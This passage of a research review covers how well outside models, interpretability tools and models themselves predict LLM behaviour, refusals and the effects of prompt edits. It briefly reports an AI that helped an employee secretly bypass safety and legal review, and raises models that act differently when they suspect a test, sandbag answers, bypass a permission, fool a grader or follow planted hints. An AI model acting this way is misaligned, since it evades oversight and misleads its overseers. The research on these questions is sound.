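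The investigator suspected that the two parameters' names caused the mistake, because "max" and "min" sound like the limits of a range. When it renamed them "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

By the thresholds already applied to the poem, that edit changed the behaviour. The same thresholds give these results for the other edits in the investigation:

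| Edit | Mistakes in 30 responses | Shift | Did the edit change the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | | |
| Rename the parameters "a" and "b" | 1 | 83 points | Yes |
| Rename them "range" and "offset" | 6 | 67 points | Yes |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 13 | 43 points | Undecided |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 17 | 30 points | Undecided |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 22 | 13 points | No |
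| Show the function without the rest of the script | 28 | 7 points | No |

Some of these effects are hard to guess. Gemma still made the mistake in 22 of 30 responses when the explanatory comment gave it the right answer. A programmer would probably expect that comment to prevent the mistake.

### A line in a system prompt

In another published case, closer to the subject of refusals, a model helped an employee secretly get around a safety review and legal oversight. The investigator traced this to a line in the system prompt that told the model to be "direct, honest, and bold". A person reading the prompt might not suspect that line, because it doesn't mention safety reviews or secrecy.

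The case resembles Guo and colleagues' experiment on roles, where the cue was also in the system prompt. But the investigator was explaining why the model helped, and a model that stops giving secret help doesn't necessarily refuse. It might advise the employee to ask openly for a faster review, which only some researchers would count as a refusal. The case is therefore evidence that one line can change how a model handles a harmful request, but it isn't a measured change from helping to refusing.

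### Turning edits into claims

Karvonen and colleagues converted up to four edits from each investigation into claims for models to judge. Each claim describes the behaviour, its original rate and one edit, and predicts that the edit would move the rate by at least 30 points. They counted a claim as true if the measured shift was at least 50 points and false if it was 15 or less, and discarded edits in between.

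The gap between the thresholds makes the labels less sensitive to noise. If an edit takes a rate from 85% to 35%, with 30 responses behind each rate, the standard error of the difference is about 11 points, so the measured shift of 50 points is nearly two standard errors above the 30 points in the claim.

The false claims are hard to spot because each describes an edit that the investigator chose to test. The model that described the edits had no information about their effects, so its wording could not reveal them. Half of the claims in the final set are true, so a forecaster that always answers "no change" scores only 50%.

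The researchers also removed claims with a vague cause, claims whose edit changed several things at once, and claims whose effect did not recur when another agent made the same edit. They did this to avoid testing forecasters on unstable details, such as a story's main character changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial rewording. For Gemma, balancing and filtering reduced 4,433 claims to 1,294. Forecasters scored a few points lower on the full set, but the main conclusions did not change.

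### A forecaster that only reads the conversation

An outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and Gemma's response, then estimated the probability that a claim was true. It saw no other examples of Gemma's behaviour. The researchers scored the estimates by AUROC, the probability that a forecaster rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

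Opus scored 0.814. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well, scoring 0.819 and 0.793. A strong model can therefore predict many effects of an edit from the conversation alone.

These scores are well below Gondil's results for predicting whether a model will refuse a given request. If the forecasts follow the two bell curves of signal detection theory, an AUROC of 0.81 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.2, compared with 2.4 to 3.5 in Gondil's study. The tasks differ in many ways, but the comparison fits the idea that the effect of a change is harder to predict than the response to a single request.

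An example in *Sample binary causal claims*, on Karvonen's website, shows that the effects of edits can be hard to predict. A user asked for a story about a grieving teenager who lives on Mount Olympus with Zeus and wears a Metallica hoodie. The title contained "Static" in 23 of 30 responses. Replacing Zeus with Poseidon hardly changed the rate, even though Zeus is the god of lightning, but replacing the Metallica hoodie with a Nike one reduced it to 1 in 30. In a version with a plain hoodie, adding headphones brought "Static" back in about 63% of titles, while adding a guitar did not.

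The balanced set also makes the forecasts look more useful than they would be on ordinary changes to a request. When Opus had to answer yes or no, it was right on 73% of the true claims and 74% of the false ones. If it did equally well on 100 variants, five of which flip the response, it would find about four of the flips but raise about 25 false alarms. Only about one in eight of its flip forecasts would then be right. It might raise fewer false alarms in practice, because many ordinary changes are more obviously irrelevant than the edits in the false claims.

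### Reading the model's internal activity

If a model's internal activity shows why it behaves as it does, an outside forecaster with access to that activity should do better. The researchers gave Opus one of three tools and let it make up to five calls per claim:

- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activity at each point in the text that the forecaster selects.
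- A sparse autoencoder breaks the activity down into features and gives a short description of each.

None of the tools helped. With different numbers of calls and amounts of output, Opus's AUROC changed by between −0.012 and +0.004, which is within the range expected by chance. GPT-5.5 did not benefit either, and Gemini did much worse with the natural-language autoencoder, falling from 0.793 to 0.654. The tools also did not help when the model under study was Qwen3-8B.

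Opus changed its yes-or-no answer on 8% to 16% of the claims after using the tools, but the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. In one conversation, a user asked what goals streamers on Twitch, a video site, tend to set. Gemma looked up the goals of the channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions suggested instead that Gemma was thinking of famous streamers, and xqc is one. After reading them, Opus lowered its probability for the claim to 32%, from 56% without the tool.

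The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. For Gemma, Opus received a description that explicitly named the detail as the cause in only three of 479 true claims. The model's activity may still contain this information in a form that these tools don't extract.

Similar tools had done well in earlier tests on models that researchers had trained to hide a secret or an odd habit. Such a secret often shows up in the model's activity as a concept that is absent from the prompt. In the conversations Karvonen and colleagues studied, the cause was an ordinary detail of the prompt, so the tools had nothing unusual to detect.

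### Asking the model itself

The researchers then trained two models, Qwen3-8B and the far larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, to judge claims about their own behaviour. Opus had investigated the smaller model, but the researchers had the larger one investigate itself because training a weak model on a much stronger model's findings might only pass on what the stronger model knows. A developer's most advanced model would also have no stronger model to investigate it.

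Qwen3-8B trained on 36,824 claims and the 397B model on 40,368, half of them true in each case. Each rate behind these claims came from only 10 responses, so the training labels are noisier than the test labels. Each claim appeared as a yes-or-no follow-up question in the original conversation, after the model's own response, so the model could see that response when it answered, as Opus could.

The researchers first tested both models on hints, which they had not specifically trained on. In one task, the model judged whether the writer of a Reddit post had behaved badly, after the user had given an opinion. In the other, it answered an MMLU question containing a cue such as a professor's suggested answer. In every test case, the model's answer agreed with the hint, and the forecaster had to say whether removing the hint would change it. Half of the answers did change:

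| Model being forecast | Forecaster | Reddit, answer changed | Reddit, answer unchanged | MMLU, answer changed | MMLU, answer unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Itself, untrained | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | Itself, trained | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Qwen3-8B | Opus 4.8 | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Itself, untrained | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Itself, trained | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
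| Qwen3.5-397B | Opus 4.8 | 32% | 3% | 62% | 3% |

The percentages show how often the forecaster predicted that the answer would change. A good forecaster has high percentages in the "changed" columns and low ones in the "unchanged" columns.

Before training, Qwen3-8B answered "yes" almost every time and the 397B model almost never did, so neither model's answers were much use as predictions. When Li and colleagues asked the untrained Qwen3-8B a similar question, it rarely predicted a change. Its untrained answers therefore probably depend more on how the question is asked than on any information it has about its own behavior.

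Training helped both models, but unevenly. Since half of the answers changed, the table implies that the trained Qwen3-8B was right about 87% of the time on the Reddit posts, compared with about 78% for Opus. On MMLU, the trained Qwen3-8B was right only about 65% of the time, compared with 83% for Opus, because it still predicted a change for more than half of the answers that stayed the same.

The trained 397B model ranked the MMLU cases well but set its cutoff for a "yes" too high. Its hit and false-alarm rates give a d′ of about 2.2, roughly the same as Opus's, but it found only 45% of the changes, while Opus found 62% with slightly more false alarms. Llama 3.1 405B had the opposite problem in Gondil's study, where it predicted refusal too readily.

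The design of the MMLU test also made prediction somewhat easier for Opus. The hints pointed to random options, including the correct one. A model that answers correctly would often have done so without the hint, so a forecaster that knows the subject can guess many of the "unchanged" cases without understanding the model.

The other test used claims from investigations that the researchers had kept out of training. Some came from WildChat and others from PETRI, an automated tool in which one AI simulates a user and puts a model through risky scenarios. On every set, both trained models scored at most 0.03 AUROC below Opus and clearly better than before training. On the unfiltered WildChat claims, Qwen3-8B beat Opus by 0.015 and the 397B model beat it by 0.033.

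This small lead isn't evidence of self-knowledge, because the trained models had seen tens of thousands of examples of their own behaviour and Opus had seen none. They may also have learned which kinds of edit the investigator tends to confirm, since the same process produced both the training claims and the test claims. The improvement on hints suggests that they learned something else as well.

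### No advantage for self-prediction

To test whether the models also used privileged access, Karvonen and colleagues ran an experiment like Binder and colleagues'. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on claims about Qwen, and then trained both on claims about Llama. Each forecaster got 23,944 training examples, with the same settings throughout. They tested the forecasters on 1,497 new claims about Qwen and 1,392 about Llama.

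Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. All four trained forecasters matched Opus or came close. A small advantage could have gone undetected, because a comparison between the trained Qwen and Opus on the same kind of test set had a margin of error of about ±0.02 AUROC. But an advantage as large as the one Li and colleagues found for Qwen would almost certainly have shown up.

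Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their results differ from those of Li and colleagues, who used the same pair of models. One of the two explanations they suggest is that the advantage is fragile. Binder and colleagues found no advantage when they tested outside influence on GPT-4o and Llama, although they found one on other tasks.

The other explanation is that privileged access takes more training to appear on a broad task. A forecaster has to learn how the target usually behaves before private information can improve its accuracy. With a single type of hint, there is little to learn, and a model might soon start to use what it knows about itself. Across thousands of unrelated behaviours, 24,000 examples may not be enough for either model to learn more than the target's usual behaviour. Researchers could test this by training on larger sets and checking whether a gap in accuracy appears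 between the two models.

The form of the question may matter too. On Li and colleagues' task, a model could forecast part of the result by answering the question itself. It can't do that when judging whether an edit would make a mistake in a long explanation 30 percentage points less common. Binder and colleagues' models also failed to predict properties of their longer responses.

Changes caused by the training itself are a less likely explanation. In a separate run, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with a drift penalty like the one Guo and colleagues used. The penalty reduced drift, but Qwen's forecasts did not improve. This run had no cross-prediction, so it can't show whether the penalty would have helped Qwen more than Llama.

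A later study by Blandfort and Pawar also counts against privileged access. When an outside model and the model being predicted were given the same record of the latter's past behaviour, the outside model made better predictions.

### When running the edit is not an option

Anyone who can send a request to a model can make the edit and see what happens, so Karvonen and colleagues accept that a good score on their test has no practical use in itself. Predictions also have no practical use in themselves for most questions about refusals, because even one response to the changed request would usually be better evidence than a forecast with an AUROC of 0.8.

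The researchers treat the test as a proxy for similar questions whose answers are unknown. They argue that a proxy is unavoidable because a forecasting method can be scored only where the answer is available some other way. A method that does well on the proxy deserves somewhat more trust in cases nobody can check, while one that fails on simple, checkable causes is unlikely to succeed on harder ones.

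In a comment on the forum version of their announcement, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the researchers describes two situations in which rerunning the prompt would not settle the question. In the first, a model refrains from serious harm because it suspects that it is being tested. Checking this would require a scenario that looks real and still lets the model do harm, which is very hard to build. In the second, a model deliberately gives subtly flawed answers in a field where people can't spot the flaws, so nobody could measure how often it does so.

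Developers already make claims of this kind. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system card in which the developer reports that a model saw its bypass of a permission as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permission had it seen doing so as illegitimate, which is a prediction about a changed situation. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating such claims as suggestive when the only evidence comes from tools that read a model's internal activity.

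It is uncertain how far results from the proxy carry over to these cases. The behaviours in system cards tend to be more complex than a mistake about a function's range. A model that writes code to fool a grader may represent what it is doing more distinctly than a model that makes such a mistake, which could make the tools more useful for these behaviours. The proxy also covers only causes that an edit to the prompt can isolate.

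Some refusals may have causes that researchers can't test by editing the request. Suppose a chatbot declines a dangerous request only because it suspects that a researcher is testing it. Adding a sentence saying the request is real may make it more suspicious, and removing every sign of a test may be impossible. The only evidence might then be the chatbot's prediction of what it would do if it believed the request was real, and researchers would have no measured response to check that prediction against.

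## Whether the reasons a model gives help others to predict it

Users seldom ask a chatbot to predict its refusals, but most refusals come with a reason, which implies how the chatbot would respond to variants of the request. To test whether these reasons are useful, researchers give them to an observer, who predicts the model's response to a changed input. Almost all of this research covers decisions other than refusals.

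Chen and colleagues were the first to test free-text explanations this way. In one example, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca, because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people seldom eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find there.

The researchers scored explanations on two properties. Generality measures how varied the questions are that an explanation helps to answer. Precision is the share of those questions on which an observer's inference from the explanation matches the model's real answer. On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of 77% to 84%, compared with about 50% for guessing. People's ratings of how plausible the explanations were had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.02), so a convincing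 explanation was hardly a better guide to the model's other answers than an unconvincing one.

Precision doesn't show how much the explanation helped, because the observer might have predicted the answer without it.

### Measuring the gain

Mayne, who led the study of decision boundaries, measured that difference with Justin Singh Kang and others in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model made and explained two-way decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon leave a company, or which people a self-driving car should hit when its brakes fail.

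The researchers assembled 7,000 pairs of similar cases, 1,000 for each of seven tasks. In six of the tasks, the paired cases were real records that differed in at most two features. Five models, four of which were also among the 18, were given the first case, the decision on it and the second case. They predicted the decision on the second case, once without the explanation and once with it.

If A₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it, the normalised simulatability gain is:

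gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

The denominator is the largest improvement possible. If an explanation raises accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 0.30, so the explanation removed 30% of the errors. A gain of 0 means the explanation made no difference, and a negative gain means it made the predictions worse.

Explanations made all 18 models easier to predict. The gain, measured as a share of the possible improvement in accuracy, ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen model to 37% for Gemma 3 4B, also a small model. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a gain of 35%. Larger models had higher gains within the Qwen family, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend.

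The explanations helped partly by correcting a bias in the predictors. Without an explanation, predictors wrongly expected the decision to change in 17% to 39% of the pairs where it stayed the same, compared with 12% to 20% when they had one. Any sensible argument for the original decision might have had this effect, whoever wrote it.

### Whose explanation is it?

The researchers therefore replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had made the same decision. These are the gains, averaged over the three strongest models in each family:

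| Family of the model being predicted | Gain with its own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's own explanation helped others predict it better than another model's explanation did, by about 2 to 4 points. But roughly nine-tenths of the gain from having an explanation remained when another model wrote it.

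One example shows where the difference comes from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a woman in an entry-level sales job would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed that she had been there less than three years, while Sonnet 4.5 stressed that her salary was low for her age and education. A second employee had a higher degree and had stayed longer. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet 4.5 that she would leave. All five predictors got each model's second prediction right when they had that model's explanation, and wrong when they had the other's.

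*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* treats this advantage as evidence of privileged access. The advantage does show that explanations carry some information specific to the model that wrote them. But the other model was explaining its own decision and had no information about the model being predicted. An outside observer that had studied hundreds of that model's decisions might have written an explanation at least as useful.

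### Explanations that mislead

For some pairs, all five predictors were wrong even though they had the explanation. The share of such pairs ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 6.4% and GPT-5.2 at 7.7%. The researchers call these explanations highly misleading, which may be too strong for some of them, because the count includes pairs that the predictors would also have got wrong without an explanation.

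In one driving dilemma, a car with failed brakes could go straight into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that keeping the current course is generally preferable to swerving. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same switch, after citing a principle against taking active measures to harm people. Anyone who relied on either explanation would have wrongly predicted that the model would go straight again.

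Each model answered each version once, so randomness could have caused either switch, although it is less likely to have caused both. Across all the tasks, randomness explains only a minority of the failures. The researchers ran Qwen3-32B many times and calculated that always predicting its most common answer to each question would give a gain of 78%, compared with 36% with the explanations.

Explanations helped least on the driving dilemmas, where the average gain was 6%, compared with 43% for predicting diabetes. Explanations of these choices made the predictions worse for all four Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models. The advantage of a model's own explanation also shrank to about 1 point. Of the seven tasks, the dilemmas are probably the closest to refusals, since models mostly justify refusals on ethical grounds.

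### Who is predicting

The gain from explanations also depends on the predictor. With explanations, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 65.0% to 76.9%, a 34% reduction in errors. Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger predictor, went from 79.4% to 84.2%, a 23% reduction. Stronger predictors already infer much of what an explanation contains.

Explanations helped people even less. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 participants to predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their average confidence from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With about 700 predictions in each condition, a 2-point difference could be chance. Some participants made worse predictions because they relied on a persuasive detail that did not affect GPT-4's answer. If the same happens with refusals,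 a user who reads a model's reason for refusing may become more confident about which rewording will work without getting better at picking it.

Karvonen and colleagues gave explanations by Qwen3-8B and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen to five predictors, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Before the Qwen models were trained on claims about their own behaviour, their explanations helped none of the predictors on the odd behaviours that the researchers had traced in real conversations. After this training, the explanations helped the weak predictors but misled the strong ones, because the Qwen models confidently named changes that often had no effect.

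The difference from Mayne and Kang's result probably comes from the inputs. A patient record has about a dozen features, and an explanation can cover most of them. In a long conversation, the cause of the model's behavior may be a detail such as a parameter name or a hoodie, which the model has no particular reason to mention. Refusals probably fall between the two, because requests are free text but the part that a model objects to is often obvious.

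### Training models to give useful reasons

Developers could also train models to give reasons that help a predictor. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Their method is the one whose uneven results Karvonen and colleagues pointed to. With planted hints, it works like this:

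1. Add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a professor's opinion, and run the model with and without it.
2. Have a second model read the reasoning and the answer given with the hint, and predict the answer without it.
3. If the prediction is wrong, have the first model rewrite its reasoning until the prediction is right, for up to ten attempts.
4. Train the first model towards reasoning that led to correct predictions and away from reasoning that did not.

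The training rewards the model for admitting that it follows hints, but doesn't stop it from following them. In one example, a woman asked whether it was wrong to eat the last donut, which her husband had been saving, and the question ended with the user's view that it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, noted that view in its reasoning and answered "no", but did not admit that the view had influenced its answer. After training, it reasoned that eating the donut was unacceptable, wrote that it would adjust its answer to match the user's view, and again answered "no".

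Training raised the score for detecting a hint's influence by about 35 points. The score combines the share of influenced answers that the second model detects with the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly identifies as uninfluenced. On a set of logic problems, the share of influenced answers it detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

The method helped far less with ordinary changes, such as asking the same question about something else, where it raised the second model's accuracy by only about 2 points. On two of the four main question sets, even that gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from its reasoning. Training on hints also did not carry over to ordinary changes.

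The training hardly improved the score on hints that argued against an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 53% to 57% on these hints, and from 34% to 72% on hints in favour of an answer. This limit may matter more for refusals, which often depend on something that counts against helping, such as a sign of bad intent. Training a model to report such influences could be just as hard, but Hase and Potts did not test refusals.

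### Supplying what was missing

A model sometimes says it rejected an option because some information was missing, and a researcher can test that reason by adding the information. Rastogi (2026) did this with quiz questions in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* The model chose among possible answers, such as films, each with a short profile. It then named an answer it had ruled out and what that answer's profile lacked. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B said it had ruled out a film because the profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence with a date of death and asked again in a new conversation, Llama switched to that film. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length did not change its choice.

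In a run with three small open models and four options per question, the named fact made the model switch to the rival in 25 cases where the irrelevant sentence did not, and the reverse happened in 7. This difference remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. But the two sentences had the same result in about 350 other cases, and the difference did not reliably reappear in a run with three other models.

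Rastogi had designed the study mainly to detect whether the named fact also mattered when added to an option that the model had not mentioned. In the same run, that effect was too weak to remain significant after the correction. The strongest result concerned only the placement of a sentence. In a run with six options, the model switched to an option because of an irrelevant sentence more often when the sentence was in the rejected rival's profile than when it was in that of an unmentioned option (36 cases against 9). The rival was probably the model's second choice, so a small change to its profile was more likely to change the outcome.

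The stated reasons were also often false. In a pilot, about a third of the specific complaints were about a fact that the profile did contain.

The design would work well for refusals. If a chatbot declines a question about medication and says it did so because the user gave no reason for asking, a researcher can add a reason and see whether it answers. The researcher would also need to try adding an irrelevant sentence as a control, because any extra text might have changed the response.

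### Rules for refusing

In one of these studies, *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) do measure refusals. They asked a model to describe in two or three sentences how it handles a category of request, including what it will not write and when it will help, and then checked that description against the model's responses to particular requests. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, stated that it would not respond to requests that invoke discrimination, but complied when a user asked for an argument that people should ignore non-western thinkers.

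They trained the model to make its rules and responses agree, and the model itself judged how well they matched from several ethical viewpoints. In one version, only the rules changed, and an outside auditor model's score for predicting refusals from them rose from 36% to 92%. If the score is plain accuracy, the auditor did worse with the original rules than it would have by guessing at random, which would fit Mittal's finding that models overstate how much they refuse. In the other version, the responses changed to fit the rules, and the failure rate on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, fell from 15.0% to 0.5%.

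A score of 92% doesn't by itself show that the rules separate the requests the model refuses from those it answers. If a model answers nine out of ten requests in a category, the rule that it generally helps would score 90%. A rule for a whole category is also less specific than the reason for a particular refusal, which should help to predict what happens when one detail changes.

### Testing the reason for a refusal

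None of these studies gave a predictor the reason for one refusal and asked which variants of the request the model would accept. The method of *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* could test this with some changes. The text of a refusal usually contains the reason, so a predictor that isn't given the explanation should be told only that the model refused. Some refusals give no reason, and asking for one may produce a reason the model would not otherwise have given. In Rastogi's study, models named a missing fact in 21% of cases unprompted and 73% when asked.

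The formula also exaggerates small differences when flips are rare. If always answering "no change" is 95% accurate, one more correct prediction per 100 gives a gain of 0.01/0.05, or 20%, and one fewer gives −20%. The test would therefore need a set with many flips.

It would also need variants whose outcome is hard to guess. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had AI predictors forecast the labels that text classifiers would assign. On several data sets, predictors that saw only the task description and the label names were right more than 70% of the time, even though the classifier was wrong on half the test items. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions. Poché and colleagues recommend including a large share of the classifier's errors, because knowing the right answer doesn't help predict the classifier's label in those cases.

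For refusals, the equivalent cases are those where a model refuses a harmless variant of a request or accepts a harmful one. One example would be Llama 3.1 8B, which refused more often when users claimed to be legal counsel. If a stated reason had led a predictor to forecast those extra refusals correctly, it would have added useful information.

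## How general knowledge can pass for self-knowledge

Most AI assistants refuse similar requests, so a chatbot can usually predict its own refusals from how assistants generally behave, even without any information specific to itself.

Suppose two chatbots receive the same 100 requests and respond differently to only eight. A forecaster that knows what assistants usually refuse could be right about both chatbots on the other 92. On each of the eight, it gives the same answer for both chatbots and is right about only one, so it averages 96% across the two. A chatbot with perfect self-knowledge would score 100% on its own responses, only four points higher, and that difference comes entirely from the eight requests.

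Three recent studies tried to separate the two kinds of knowledge. None of them measured refusals.

### Guessing a temperature from a sentence

The first concerns sampling temperature, the randomness setting. Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan asked a model to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether the temperature was high or low. They counted a correct answer as introspection if the temperature had helped to cause it. Song and colleagues disagree in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. They compare the model to a patient who wakes up, reads a thermometer that someone else used on him, and correctly says that he has a fever, which anyone who read the thermometer could also say.

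A repeat of the experiment used two OpenAI and two Google models at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. The models wrote a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). All four nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence. Their reports seem to have come from general knowledge of what high-temperature text tends to look like, applied to their own output.

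In a second experiment, each model also judged sentences by the other three. Models judging their own sentences did no better than models judging another model's. But none did better than guessing, so there was no success to attribute to either privileged access or general knowledge. Temperature is also unusually hard for a model to determine, because the software applies it after the network has calculated the probability of each word, and the network never receives the setting. A tendency to refuse, by contrast, comes from the network itself.

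Song and colleagues propose a stricter definition of introspection, in which a process must give more reliable information about a model's internal states than any process a third party could use with the same or less compute. This is hard to meet for refusals, because a third party can send the model the request. In Larsen's tests of Llama 3.1 8B, a single run usually agreed with the majority of 20. A forecast would have to be more accurate than a single run with the same compute, or as accurate with less. The third party in Binder and colleagues' comparison is easier to beat, because it learns from past examples and can't run the model on the new request.

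### Asking about AI agents in general

Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's forecasts of itself with forecasts that left the model out. They tested nine models from six companies, three of them both with and without reasoning. Each of their nine evaluations measured a behaviour under many conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, a condition was an academic subject, and the model had to predict how often it would abandon a correct answer on that subject when the user insisted on another. The score was the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. These are the averages over the evaluations:

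| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself, with a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general, with the same description | 0.16 |
| The model, asked about itself, with the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general, with the exact test items | 0.28 |
| Other models, each asked about itself, with the exact test items | 0.35 |
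| The measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

The best predictor of a model's behaviour was how other models behaved. Blandfort and Pawar also found that a model's answers matched its own behaviour only slightly better than they matched the behaviour of other models, with correlations of 0.27 and 0.25.

Self-knowledge can't improve a forecast much if all models behave alike. The researchers therefore estimated how much of each behaviour was specific to a model:

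model-specific share = 1 − (r/c)²

Here r is the correlation between a model's rates and the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 1 − 0.44, or 0.56. The estimates ranged from about 0.04 for accuracy on exam questions to about 0.97 for an evaluation in which the model acts as an airline's customer service agent.

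The airline evaluation is the closest of the nine to a test of refusals. A simulated user keeps asking for something that the airline's policy forbids, and the researchers count how often the model complies. The models differed a great deal here, so self-knowledge could have helped them forecast their own behaviour. Their forecasts of themselves correlated with their behaviour at only 0.11, even when they were given the exact items. General knowledge did no better, as forecasts about AI agents in general and the behaviour of the other models both correlated at −0.09. Each model's score is based on at most seven conditions, so the test could have missed a moderate amount of self-knowledge.

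Models did consistently describe themselves as less prone to harmful behavior than AI agents in general. When working from a description, they put their own rate of harmful behavior 15 percentage points lower. On a test of whether an agent uses a forbidden tool under pressure, they denied that they would use it in almost every case, but their answers about agents in general still distinguished riskier situations from safer ones.

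A similar bias could lead a model to predict more refusals than it makes, as Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.1 405B did in Gondil's experiment. That bias can't explain all the prediction errors, because Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 predicted slightly fewer refusals than they made.

### Two conditions for introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel set two conditions for introspection in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. The first is privileged access, which they define as a report that depends on internal states beyond what the input provides. The second is second-order computation, which means the report must come from a representation about another representation, such as "my answer was a guess". Using internal states isn't enough, because a model does that when it labels a film review as positive, and nobody takes this as introspection. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number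 got too large might also always be right without monitoring itself in any richer sense.

Singh and colleagues then re-examined earlier experiments. In one, researchers had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's internal activity, and the model learned from examples to predict each sentence's group. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers to make the same prediction from the numerical codes that represent words before the network processes them in context. The classifiers did at least as well as the model, so the task didn't require access to the model's activity.

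In another experiment, the groups reflected how strongly a model held to a fact it knew when the prompt contradicted that fact. On one version of the task, Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. Classifiers that saw only the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 50% and 57%.

In a third experiment, from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added a pattern representing a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a Claude model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. The prompt doesn't contain the concept, so passing this test requires privileged access.

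But the model may notice only that something is odd. Singh and colleagues tested this on open models by adding trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, without changing the model's activity. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported injected thoughts on these trials too. When the models could choose between an injected thought and a manipulated prompt, they couldn't reliably tell them apart. Nobody outside Anthropic can run this check on Claude.

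The best-controlled positive result in their review is an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o to make choices for 100 invented people. Each person had random weights for five features of, for example, a flat or a refrigerator. The training data contained the choices but never the weights. When GPT-4o was asked to report the weights, its answers correlated at 0.54 with the weights revealed by its choices. Models without the training could not guess the weights.

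A similar experiment on refusals would ask a chatbot how much it matters to its decision that the target of a poem is a real person, compared with the tone or the audience. This question is closer to asking for a reason than any request for a yes-or-no prediction is.

This is how the experiments fare against the two conditions:

| Experiment | Privileged access | Second-order computation |
|---|---|---|
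| Predicting groups based on the model's own activity | Not shown, because the words are enough | Not shown |
| Predicting how firmly the model holds a belief | Not shown, because the names are enough | Not shown |
| Noticing an injected concept | Met by design | Open, because noticing something odd could be enough |
| Self-prediction by Binder and colleagues | Met | Not shown, because self-simulation could be enough |
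| Reporting learned weights | Met, unless the observer can sample the model's choices | Open, because the model may recall a stored fact |

### The case for a looser standard

Binder and colleagues' definition of introspection excludes certain sources of information but doesn't specify how a model must reach its answer. When they announced their results on the forum LessWrong, readers objected that the hypothetical question only rephrased the original one. A trained model asked for the third letter of the response it would give could ignore the hypothetical, answer the original question and pick out the letter.

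In the discussion under *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), one of the researchers replied that even imagining a request could teach a model something true about itself. People who imagine the trolley problem, where they can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people, may discover something about their values. In the same way, a chatbot that imagines being asked for a poem about a fictional colleague, and finds that it would write the poem, has learned something about what it objects to.

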